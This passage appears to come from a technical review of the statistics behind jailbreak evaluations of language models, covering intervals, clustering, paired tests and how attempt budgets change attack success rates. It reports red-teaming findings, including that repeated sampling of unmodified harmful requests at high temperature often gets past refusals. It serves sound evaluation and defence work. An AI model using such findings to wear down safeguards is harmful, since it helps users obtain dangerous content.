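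Bowyer and colleagues' advice conflicts with *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem. The disagreement is mostly about test size, since Miller's main examples have thousands of questions and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for tests that large. For jailbreaks, the number of successes also matters. With five successes in 5,000 prompts, the normal interval is still noticeably too low, so the Wilson interval is the safer default even for a large test.

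### When no attack succeeds

If the true success rate is $p$, one independent attack prompt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the highest true rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no successes:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This upper bound is about 5.8% for 50 prompts, 0.30% for 1,000 and 0.06% for 5,000. For large $n$ it is close to $3/n$. The bound is one-sided because the tester only needs to know how high the rate could be. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit for 50 prompts is higher, at 7.1%.

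The same reasoning applies when every attempt succeeds. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), a study of jailbreak defences, gives $0.025^{1/n}$ as the lower limit of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true rate after $n$ successes out of $n$. Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a true rate of 48%, and a tester needs six out of six to conclude that the attack works more than half the time.

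The zero-success bound assumes the results are independent. Suppose a tester applies 100 attacks to each of 50 base prompts and none of the 5,000 attack prompts succeeds. If a system that refuses a request under one attack always refuses it under the others, the test contains only 50 independent results. The bound is then 5.8%, not the 0.06% calculated from 5,000 independent results.

The prompts must also represent the population of interest. A bound of 0.06% on the failure rate for fraud prompts does not apply to weapons prompts, and a bound from last year's attacks does not apply to new ones.

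### Small categories in a large test

Applying eleven attacks to the 264 base prompts in the MLCommons benchmark, on eight systems, would produce 23,232 responses, but the rate for a single hazard category may come from far fewer. The baseline rate for violent crimes is 1.56%, which matches three unsafe responses out of 192. The Wilson interval for that result runs from about 0.5% to 4.5%, so the highest plausible rate is more than eight times the lowest.

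That interval is probably still too narrow, because the 192 responses come from only 24 base prompts. If one system answers a badly worded request, others may answer it too. Results for a single system are even less certain. A system that responds safely to all 24 base prompts in a category could have a true unsafe rate of up to 11.7%.

The base prompts are not a random sample of the requests within each hazard, as Maple and colleagues warn, so a confidence interval applies at best to requests that the same screening might have selected.

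A report should give the number of base prompts, attack prompts and successes for every rate it publishes, so readers can calculate the interval themselves. Miller similarly recommends listing the number of groups of related questions beside the total number of questions.

### The design effect

Attack prompts made from the same base prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance of the measured rate. With $m$ attack prompts for each base prompt, it is

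$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho.$$

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike results from the same base prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different base prompts, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the total number of attack prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

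Suppose a tester applies eleven attacks to each of 264 base prompts and $\rho$ is 0.3. The design effect is $1+10\times0.3=4$, so the 2,904 attack prompts provide as much information as 726 independent ones. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so it doubles. For an ASR of 20%, it rises from about ±1.5 to ±2.9 percentage points.

Adding attacks does little to solve this problem. Using 22 attacks per base prompt doubles the number of attack prompts to 5,808 but raises the effective sample size only from 726 to 796. Even an unlimited number of attacks could not raise it above 880, which is 264 divided by 0.3. Doubling the number of base prompts instead takes the same number of queries as doubling the attacks, but raises the effective sample size to 1,452.

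The value of 0.3 is an illustration, but Miller's results show that it is plausible for at least one similar design. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 questions, each in ten languages, much as a jailbreak test has base prompts in several disguises. When Miller allowed for the repeated questions, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error.

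Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula's predictions against real results from language models. One test used mathematics problems made by changing details in templates. The score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about the same width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

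The value of $\rho$ was about 0.74 for these templates but only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. Different attacks on one base prompt are probably less alike than problems that differ only in small details, but testers should estimate $\rho$ from earlier results instead of guessing. In Qiu's study, ten earlier sets of programming results were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new system to within about 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects.

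The choice of groups also affects the estimate. Qiu grouped another set of mathematics problems by subject and difficulty, and the formula fitted well when the mix changed from one draw to the next. But the problem disappeared when every draw had the same mix. Likewise, a jailbreak test that always uses 24 base prompts per hazard category has no sampling error from a changing mix of hazards. The tester should estimate $\rho$ within categories to avoid counting differences between fraud and weapons as similarity between attack prompts.

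### Resampling whole base prompts

Testers often calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap. They draw thousands of new samples from their results, with replacement, calculate the success rate in each sample, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of those rates. The interval depends on the unit they draw, such as individual results or base prompts with all their results.

Suppose a small test has ten base prompts and ten attacks on each. All ten attacks succeed on two of the base prompts, and none succeeds on the other eight, so the ASR is 20%. A spreadsheet of the results has 100 rows, one per attack prompt. If the tester resamples rows, the interval runs from about 12% to 28%. If the tester draws ten whole base prompts each time and keeps all ten results for each, the interval runs from 0% to 50%.

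The second interval is much more realistic because the system's behaviour depended entirely on the request, and the tester tried only ten. Resampling rows mixes results from all ten requests into every new sample, so it doesn't account for the possibility that another set of ten would have contained no vulnerable requests, or five.

Miller's clustered standard error reaches a similar result without resampling. When every base prompt has the same number of attack prompts, it is almost the same as calculating one success rate per base prompt and treating these as the observations:

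$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{b=1}^{B}(r_b-\bar{r})^2}{B(B-1)}}.$$

$B$ is the number of base prompts, $r_b$ is the success rate for base prompt $b$, and $\bar{r}$ is the average of those rates.

Both methods need a reasonable number of base prompts. When Qiu resampled whole templates, 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For the programming tasks, this fell to 53% with two projects and 0% with one, because a single project gives no information about how much projects differ. A bootstrap also gives an interval from 0% to 0% if no attack succeeds.

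For such small tests, Qiu instead calculated the ordinary interval and widened it by the square root of the design effect, using a $\rho$ from earlier data. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for the mathematics problems. The correction worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage of 76% for the most concentrated set. Many jailbreak researchers count successes this way, so they need to check the correction on their own kind of score.

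### Repeated runs of the same prompts

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, study how much attack success rates vary when researchers repeat the same procedure. They calculate Wilson intervals from 1,000 prompts and five random seeds, the starting values for an attack's random choices. They count each combination of prompt and seed as one case, so $n$ is 5,000.

These intervals are too narrow if the five runs on each prompt are correlated and the rate is meant to apply to other prompts. A correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ would reduce the effective sample size to about 2,270 and make the correct interval about one and a half times as wide. If the five runs always agreed, the effective sample size would be 1,000 and the correct interval would be more than twice as wide.

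The main text also mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts, where changing one verdict moves the rate by 10 percentage points. An ASR of 80% on ten independent prompts has a Wilson interval from 49% to 94%, and running each prompt five times would not narrow it much if the runs usually agreed. With 5,000 independent prompts, the interval would extend about 1 point either side of 80%.

Pratap and colleagues' confidence intervals may also be too narrow. The paper reports that one defence missed 91 jailbreaks in 283 records, a rate of 32.2% with an interval from 27.0% to 37.8%. The researchers ran each prompt at three settings of the defence. If the three results for a prompt were usually the same, the records would contain only about 94 independent results, and the interval would be about 24% to 42%.

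If the tester only wants to describe a fixed set of prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and NIST found that the usual formula then makes intervals too wide. An interval based on 5,000 combinations of prompt and seed, drawn from 1,000 prompts, is therefore likely to be too wide for those prompts and too narrow for the population they represent.

### Comparing two systems on the same prompts

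When two systems receive the same prompts, a tester can compare them prompt by prompt. This removes much of the chance variation, because a prompt that is difficult for one system is often difficult for the other.

In an invented test with 264 base prompts and no attacks, system A responds unsafely to 30 prompts and system B to 20. Both respond unsafely to 15 of them. The difference in rates is 3.8 percentage points. If the tester treats the two sets of results as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to 8.8 points, so B might be no safer than A.

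But the systems behaved differently on only 20 prompts. A alone failed on 15 of those, and B alone on five. A paired interval, which is based on the differences on individual prompts, runs from 0.5 to 7.1 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results, calculates how often a fair coin would split 20 tosses at least as unevenly as 15 to 5. That would happen about 4% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that A is worse.

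When each base prompt has several attacks, the tester should first calculate each system's success rate on every base prompt, then subtract one system's rate from the other's. The resulting 264 differences, one per base prompt, already account for the relationship between attacks that share a base prompt. For smaller tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian calculation, because all the non-Bayesian methods they simulated gave unreliable intervals with few questions. They consider an unpaired Bayesian calculation a reasonable and simpler alternative.

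A paired comparison requires the results for each prompt, or at least the number of prompts on which each system alone failed, so readers can't do one from two published percentages. Benchmark developers could publish these counts while keeping their prompts private, although counts for dangerous categories may be too sensitive.

### Choosing a sample size

A tester who wants to estimate one rate with a margin of $E$ either side can rearrange the normal formula:

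$$n = \frac{z^2p(1-p)}{E^2}\times\text{design effect}.$$

For an expected rate of 5% and a margin of 1 percentage point, the formula gives 1,825 independent prompts. With eleven attacks per base prompt and a $\rho$ of 0.3, the tester needs four times as many, about 7,300 attack prompts from 664 base prompts. The formula is unsuitable for very rare failures, where the tester can use the zero-success bound instead.

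For a comparison, the tester decides what difference would matter, $\delta$, and how likely the test should be to detect it. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, Miller's formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right).$$

The first term in brackets, $\omega^2$, measures how much the true difference between the systems varies from prompt to prompt. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each system's responses to one prompt vary, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of responses per prompt. In Miller's example with 198 questions, averaging ten responses per question instead of using one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to under 8. More responses per prompt can't reduce $\omega^2$, so beyond some point the tester needs more prompts.

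If each system gives one response per prompt, the whole bracket equals the share of prompts on which the systems disagree, minus $\delta^2$. If the true rates are 20% and 17% and the systems disagree on 10% of prompts, a paired test needs about 865 prompts to detect the difference. Testing each system on separate prompts would take about 2,630 prompts per system.

These calculations don't account for bias, which can make the interval from a larger sample more misleading. Suppose the true ASR is 20%, but a judge's mistakes raise the expected measured rate to 22%. With 200 independent prompts, the 95% interval contains the true rate about 90% of the time, but with 5,000 prompts it does so only about 7% of the time. Unrepresentative prompts can have the same effect. The interval also doesn't account for changes a developer makes to the system after the test.

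### Testing many differences

Large benchmarks allow many comparisons, and some differences will look important by chance. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in eleven hazard categories takes 308 comparisons. If all the systems were equally safe, about 15 of these comparisons would still be expected to show a difference in tests with a 5% false-alarm rate.

Pratap and colleagues tried five defences on each of six models. In 11 of the 30 combinations, the ASR was higher with the defence than without it. They state that they treated the prompts as unpaired and didn't adjust for the number of comparisons.

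The largest increase was for Microsoft's Phi-4, from 24% to 38% of 100 prompts, with a defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt. By the paper's own method, the p-value is about 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the true rates were equal. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 30 comparisons the threshold is 0.0017, and this increase doesn't meet it. IBM's Granite 4.1 improved from 56% to 28% with another defence, and the p-value of about 0.00006 is well below the threshold.

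A paired analysis might still support the Phi-4 finding. Both conditions used 100 prompts per model. If these were the same prompts, and the defence turned 14 refusals into failures and never did the reverse, the paired p-value would be about 0.0001. If it changed many results in both directions, the evidence would be weaker. We can't tell which happened from the two percentages alone.

Bonferroni's correction can hide real differences when there are hundreds of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false alarm but misses fewer real differences. For 30 comparisons, the tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by 30, the next with 0.05 divided by 29, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For an exploratory search, the Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the reported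 differences. That suits a developer who will investigate each difference, but a public claim that one system is safer than another needs the stricter standard of Bonferroni or Holm. A tester can also choose a few main comparisons in advance and label the rest exploratory.

### Hierarchical models for small categories

A category with only 24 base prompts gives a very uncertain rate on its own. A hierarchical model improves the estimate by assuming that the categories have something in common. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report, recommend considering a version called a generalised linear mixed model. For a jailbreak test, it could take the form

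$$\log\frac{p_{hba}}{1-p_{hba}} = \mu+u_h+v_b+w_a.$$

Here $p_{hba}$ is the probability that attack $a$ succeeds on base prompt $b$ in hazard category $h$. The overall level is $\mu$, and the other terms raise or lower it for the category, the base prompt and the attack. Modelling the logarithm of the odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The term for each base prompt also accounts for clustering.

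The model estimates how much categories differ and uses this to decide how far to move each category's rate towards the overall rate. A simpler model that Bowyer and colleagues use for related questions shows the effect. Applied to hazard categories, with known values for the overall rate $\theta$ and the similarity between categories $d$, it gives

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{x_h+d\theta}{n_h+d}.$$

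The category has $x_h$ successes in $n_h$ independent prompts, and the overall rate $\theta$ has the same weight as $d$ prompts. If $\theta$ is 10% and $d$ is 20, a category with no successes in 24 prompts has an estimated rate of 4.5% instead of 0%. A category with no successes in 2,400 prompts would have an estimated rate below 0.1%, because its own data far outweigh the 20 prompts' worth of weight given to the overall rate.

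This adjustment usually reduces the average error across categories, but it can be wrong for the category that matters most. With the same values, six successes in 24 prompts about weapons would give an estimate of 18% instead of 25%. That reduction is reasonable if weapons resemble the other categories, but it would understate the risk if the system is particularly weak there. The tester can include severity in the model, so that the estimate for a severe category moves towards those for other severe categories, but two or three such categories give little information about how similar they are.

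The evidence for these models is encouraging but limited. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with related questions, only the hierarchical Bayesian method gave correct coverage at every sample size. However, the data were simulated from the same model that the method assumed, which made the test easier than a real one. NIST compared methods on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The mixed models gave scores similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals, but needed more assumptions, some of which NIST says testers can check against the data.

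Mixed models can also help with planning, because they separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. In NIST's example, the language models averaged about 83% on both a task about tables and a task about logical arguments, but on the table task their performance varied more between questions and less between answers to the same question. If a hazard category shows the table task's pattern, with attacks that nearly always succeed on some requests and nearly always fail on others, the tester should add base prompts. If success on the same request changes from run to run, repeated runs are more useful.

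Testers who publish a modelled rate should print the raw count beside it. For a severe category with no failures in 24 independent base prompts, the count alone supports an upper bound of 11.7% on the failure rate. Any smaller upper bound from the model depends on the other categories being similar.

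## How the number of attempts changes the result

A success rate measured with one attempt per prompt describes an attacker who tries each prompt once. But an attacker who gets a refusal can send the request again, and the next answer may be different because many systems choose their words partly at random. The attempt budget is the number of tries a tester allows on one base prompt before scoring it as a failure for the attacker. Changing the budget changes what the success rate measures, so two rates can differ widely even when the attack, the prompts and the target system are the same.

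### Three definitions of success

Take a single base prompt on which each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $K$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

Under a stricter definition, the prompt counts only if all $k$ attempts succeed, which has probability $p^k$. The table compares the two definitions for ten attempts.

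| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in 10 | Success on all 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 65.1% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 34.9% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90.4% |

The middle column matters to someone who needs a dangerous answer only once. Someone who wants to publish a jailbreak or build it into a tool cares more about the last column, because the jailbreak has to work every time.

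The formula assumes that the chance of success, $p$, is the same for every attempt and that the attempts are independent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts, but warns that the formula may not describe an attacker who learns from each refusal. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, deals with this by counting an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial with its own budget.

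Attempts can also be too similar to count separately. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this fault in their own tests for *Depth, Not Breadth*. They sent an identical attack prompt 100 times to a system set to pick the most likely words, so the answers differed only through tiny numerical variations in the software, although no single response looked wrong. They recommend checking for this by counting the distinct responses to each prompt and dividing the median count by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that the attempts really differed. A low result needs an explanation, which may be harmless, such as a filter that sends the same refusal every time.

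### Two models with the same average

In a hypothetical test, a tester sends each of 100 base prompts 100 times to model X and 100 times to model Y. On model X, every prompt has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. On model Y, one prompt always succeeds and the other 99 never do. Both models have an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% on one attempt, and each produces about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts.

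On model X, an attacker with 100 attempts per prompt succeeds on $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63.4%, of the prompts. On model Y the figure is still 1%.

The tester can see the difference only in the counts for each prompt. Model X would typically have about 37 prompts with no successes, 37 with one, 18 with two and 8 with more. Model Y would have 99 prompts with no successes and one prompt with 100 successes. A tester who kept only the total could not work out the success rate for more than one attempt per prompt.

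For $B$ prompts with different success probabilities $p_b$, the rate within $K$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR}@K = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[1-(1-p_b)^K\right].$$

Putting the average probability into the simple formula gives the highest possible value for the expected share of prompts broken. Any variation in probability between prompts lowers that share, because an easy prompt counts only once however many attempts succeed.

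Assuming that every prompt is equally vulnerable can cause a large error. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, 3.16% of attempts succeeded against a defended version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Under that assumption, about 96% of prompts would have succeeded at least once within 100 attempts, but the researchers measured 22%.

They also compared two defences on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The first stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the second 95.6%, so attempts succeeded about twenty times as often against the second. But when an attacker had 100 attempts at each prompt, the first failed on 12 of the 100 prompts and the second on 10, a difference too small to rank them.

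*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an attacker moves to a new, randomly chosen request after every attempt, the chance of at least one success depends only on the average success rate, not on how the rate varies between requests. For both Model X and Model Y, the chance of at least one success in 100 such attempts would be 63.4%. A company can use the average rate to estimate whether any harmful request in a day's traffic will get through, but it needs the counts for each prompt to estimate what a persistent attacker can do with one request.

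### Rates for smaller budgets

A tester who has recorded 100 attempts on every prompt can calculate the success rate for any smaller budget without running new tests. If prompt $b$ had $c_b$ successes in $M$ attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-\binom{M-c_b}{K}\bigg/\binom{M}{K}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $K$ recorded attempts that contain no success. With three successes in 100 attempts and a budget of ten attempts, the fraction is 72.7%, so the estimated chance of at least one success is 27.3%. Averaging these estimates over the prompts gives the ASR for that budget.

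The formula comes from tests of models that write computer code. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, its estimates are correct on average. The shortcut of putting the observed rate of 3% into $1-(1-p)^{10}$ gives 26.3%, and its estimates are too low on average. The gap widens as the budget grows. For a prompt with one success in 100 attempts, the shortcut gives only a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, even though the test produced one.

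Many testers save money by stopping work on a prompt after its first success. If they record which attempt succeeded, they can still report the share of prompts broken within each budget, but dividing all successes by all attempts no longer gives the one-attempt rate. For example, if one prompt always succeeds and another never does, a test with a budget of 100 attempts per prompt ends with one success in 101 attempts, about 1%, although the average chance of success on one attempt is 50%. Counting only the first attempt on each prompt avoids this error.

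### A comparison of 392 tries with one

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others compared two attacks using clearly different numbers of attempts. The paper reported success rates of 89% for its new method and 31% for an established one on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model.

For each base prompt, the new method tried 49 combinations of the settings that control how the model chooses its words, and took eight responses from each. A scoring model chose the best of these 392 responses for the judge to assess. The established attack spent 500 steps improving its prompt, but the researchers then took only one response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would give a 98% chance of at least one success. The reviewers suggest that it would have been fairer to test 392 of the prompts that the established attack produced along the way.

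Chouldechova and colleagues tested an earlier paper's conclusion that some settings make models more vulnerable. They used the same 100 base prompts on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and collected 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% for almost every setting, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

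At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average success rate hardly changed, but the model became less like model Y and more like model X. The settings therefore mattered mainly when each prompt was tried many times.

An attack should have to beat repeated sampling with unmodified prompts, because repetition alone can be very effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0, to each of the 160 unmodified prompts by Chu and colleagues. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had given 17 attacks about 50 tries each. The best reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

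The two results aren't strictly comparable because the judges differed. Many of the 160 prompts were also not clearly harmful, and Chu and colleagues had reported 31% success on this model with one try per unmodified prompt. The temperature of 2.0 was also unusually high. The experiment is still a good reason to give unmodified prompts as many attempts as any attack gets, because otherwise readers can't tell how much of an attack's success comes from repetition.

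### Reversed rankings and repeated requests

The attack with the highest success rate on one attempt may not have the highest after many. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that was less successful on one attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.6% of prompts, compared with 75.2% for the other. This is the pattern to expect when one attack has a small chance of success on many prompts and the other has a high chance on fewer.

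Nguyen and colleagues reported a larger reversal in October 2026, but its cause is less clear. They ran two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, with 50 base prompts. Under the original rules, an attack called DeepInception got one response per prompt and succeeded on 32%. A rewriting attack got up to 25 responses, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and succeeded on 64%. When the researchers limited both attacks to five responses per prompt, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so rewriting went from 32 percentage points ahead to 50 behind.

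To reach the new limit, they cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one. The attack therefore lost four starting points as well as 20 responses, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. They didn't repeat the complete experiment, so they make no claim of statistical significance. The result still shows that a ranking of attacks can depend on the budget rules, so a report needs to give the number of searches and the stopping rule as well as the maximum number of responses.

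The same study also tested the effect of repeating requests without any attack. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. In their main test, with one response per request, the success rate for this model was zero under all three judging methods. With 100 responses per request, the results were as follows.

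| Judging method | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---:|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| AI judge scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by the researchers | about 42% |

The refusal-phrase check counted incoherent answers as successes if they contained no refusal. Allowing more attempts per prompt magnifies this kind of error. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, it will record at least one success within 100 attempts for 63% of the prompts the system always handles safely.

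The AI judge's 50% is more credible because it roughly matches the manual reading, although nobody had formally validated either. If that figure is right, the earlier result of zero was a poor guide to what a persistent user could obtain. If all 50 requests were equally vulnerable, a 50% success rate within 100 attempts would imply about a 0.7% chance of success per attempt, and a test with one attempt per request would show no successes about 71% of the time.

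Counting any success also gives a weak answer the same value as a detailed one. In one test, Zhang and colleagues graded every successful response for usable detail. The attack succeeded at least once on 67 of 100 prompts, but only 24 prompts produced a response with specifics that would help someone act. A tester with severity labels should report both counts, because the larger one includes prompts whose best answer was of little use.

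### Success on every run

Monteuuis and colleagues argue that the usual ASR is too high because it includes jailbreaks that worked once by luck. They propose counting an attack prompt as successful only if all $k$ evaluations label the result harmful. They applied this rule to four attacks on five open-weight models, using two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges.

Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 reduced the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge tested. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

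With the judge's temperature at zero, the success rate was the same for one evaluation as for ten, so the researchers conclude that randomness in the judge caused the entire decline. At a judge temperature of 1.0, the effect was much larger, and one attack's success rate over ten evaluations fell from 86% to 32%. The paper presents the decline as evidence that jailbreaks are unreliable, but the experiment mainly shows that a random judge makes ASR unstable. It is weaker evidence about how often a published jailbreak would fail when reused.

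The rule also assumes that the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of missing a harmful response in each evaluation, it will reject about 40% of harmful responses at least once in ten evaluations. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes the instability with less computation, but its verdicts can still be consistently wrong.

Requiring repeated success makes more sense when someone is choosing which attack prompts to keep. Monteuuis and colleagues compared accepting a prompt after one success with accepting it only after ten. Under the stricter rule, the share of accepted prompts that passed all ten evaluations in later tests was 12 to 30 percentage points higher. Two papers could therefore use the same attack and report rates up to 30 percentage points apart because of an unstated difference in how they selected prompts.

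The researchers also advise that evaluators need not report the target system's temperature, because changing it moved their rates by at most 18 points in no consistent direction. That advice doesn't apply when a prompt is given several attempts and any success counts. In the experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, temperature strongly affected success within 49 tries but barely changed success on a single try.

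### The best configuration and the union of all

Most attacks have settings, and trying several configurations on one base prompt also amounts to making several attempts. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured how much a report leaves out when it gives only the best configuration. They used 100 base prompts from HarmBench, with nine configurations of one attack and 36 of another. For each combination of attack and model, they calculated the average success rate, the best rate, and the share of prompts on which at least one configuration succeeded, which they call union coverage.

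| Attack and target model | Configurations | Average (%) | Best (%) | Union (%) | Union minus best (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First attack, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7 | 69 | 88 | 19 |
| First attack, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6 | 75 | 93 | 18 |
| Second attack, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9 | 81 | 100 | 19 |
| Second attack, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1 | 52 | 85 | 33 |
| Second attack, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7 | 17 | 43 | 26 |

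The best configuration succeeded on 17% of prompts. A developer who knew only this figure would badly underestimate how many prompts someone could succeed on by trying all 36 configurations. The figure is also higher than the success rate to expect from a randomly chosen configuration. To measure this second gap, the researchers propose dividing the difference between the best and average rates by the best rate. The result was between 0.31 and 0.43 for the first attack and between 0.80 and 0.86 for the second.

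They interpret the gap between the best configuration and the union as a sign that different configurations break different prompts. Their figures don't establish this, because the union also gets more attempts. In the shortest version of the first attack, three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the prompts for Mistral-7B, and at least one template succeeded on 48%. If the three attempts were independent and all the prompts were equally difficult, the same rates would give 49%. Comparing the union with three tries of the best template would show how much the variety of templates adds, provided that the responses vary between tries.

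The average also depends on which configurations the tester includes. For the second attack on Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. Without them, the average would rise from 15.9% to 27.3%, while the best rate and the union would stay the same. Readers therefore need the full list of configurations and their success rates.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

A test of 1,000 attempts on each of 159 prompts takes 159,000 responses for every combination of attack and target system. Feng and colleagues developed a way to estimate the result from a tenth of that number. The calculation depends on three assumptions:

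- each prompt has a fixed chance of success per attempt;
- attempts on the same prompt are independent;
- the chances vary across prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution gives the expected share of prompts that are still unbroken after $N$ attempts. For large $N$, it is approximately

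$$1-\text{ASR}@N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter $\alpha$ describes how many prompts have a very small chance of success. With a small $\alpha$, many prompts are extremely resistant and extra attempts break them slowly. (One passage of the paper states the reverse, but the formula is clear.)

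The researchers first estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the number of successes on each prompt. They then start from the rate measured after $n$ attempts and project it forward:

$$\text{ASR}@N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If an attack has broken 60% of prompts after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the unbroken share should fall from 40% to about 20% after 1,000 attempts, which raises the success rate to about 80%.

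Feng and colleagues tested the method on all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts differed from the measured rate by 1.66 percentage points on average. The simpler method of putting each prompt's observed rate into $1-(1-p)^N$ was off by 12.04 points, largely because a prompt with no success in 100 attempts gets a predicted rate of zero. The new method's worst error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, so they are not reliable upper limits.

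The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Using data from 200 attempts per prompt, it predicted that one attack would need 466 attempts to reach 95% success, and the measured number was 484. For another attack, it predicted about 382 attempts, and the measured number was 320.

These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, but they don't show that much larger extrapolations would be accurate. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will usually have had no successes after 100 attempts, just like a prompt that can never succeed, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within 1,000. Predictions for many more attempts therefore depend on how many prompts are of each kind, which is the hardest thing to estimate from the data.

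A beta distribution also gives every prompt some chance of success, so the predicted ASR approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. In the paper's extension, a share $\pi$ of prompts never succeeds, so the rate levels off at $1-\pi$. Zhang and colleagues tried a model of this kind on three defended systems, and it failed to reproduce their data.

| Target model | Measured at 100 attempts (%) | Fitted at 100 attempts (%) | Predicted at 1,000 attempts (%) |
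|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0 | 18.9 | 21.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.0 | 9.3 | 14.4 |

All three predictions for 1,000 attempts must be wrong, because they are lower than the rates measured at 100 and extra attempts can't undo a success. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. They attribute the error to using a beta distribution when some of their prompts succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely.

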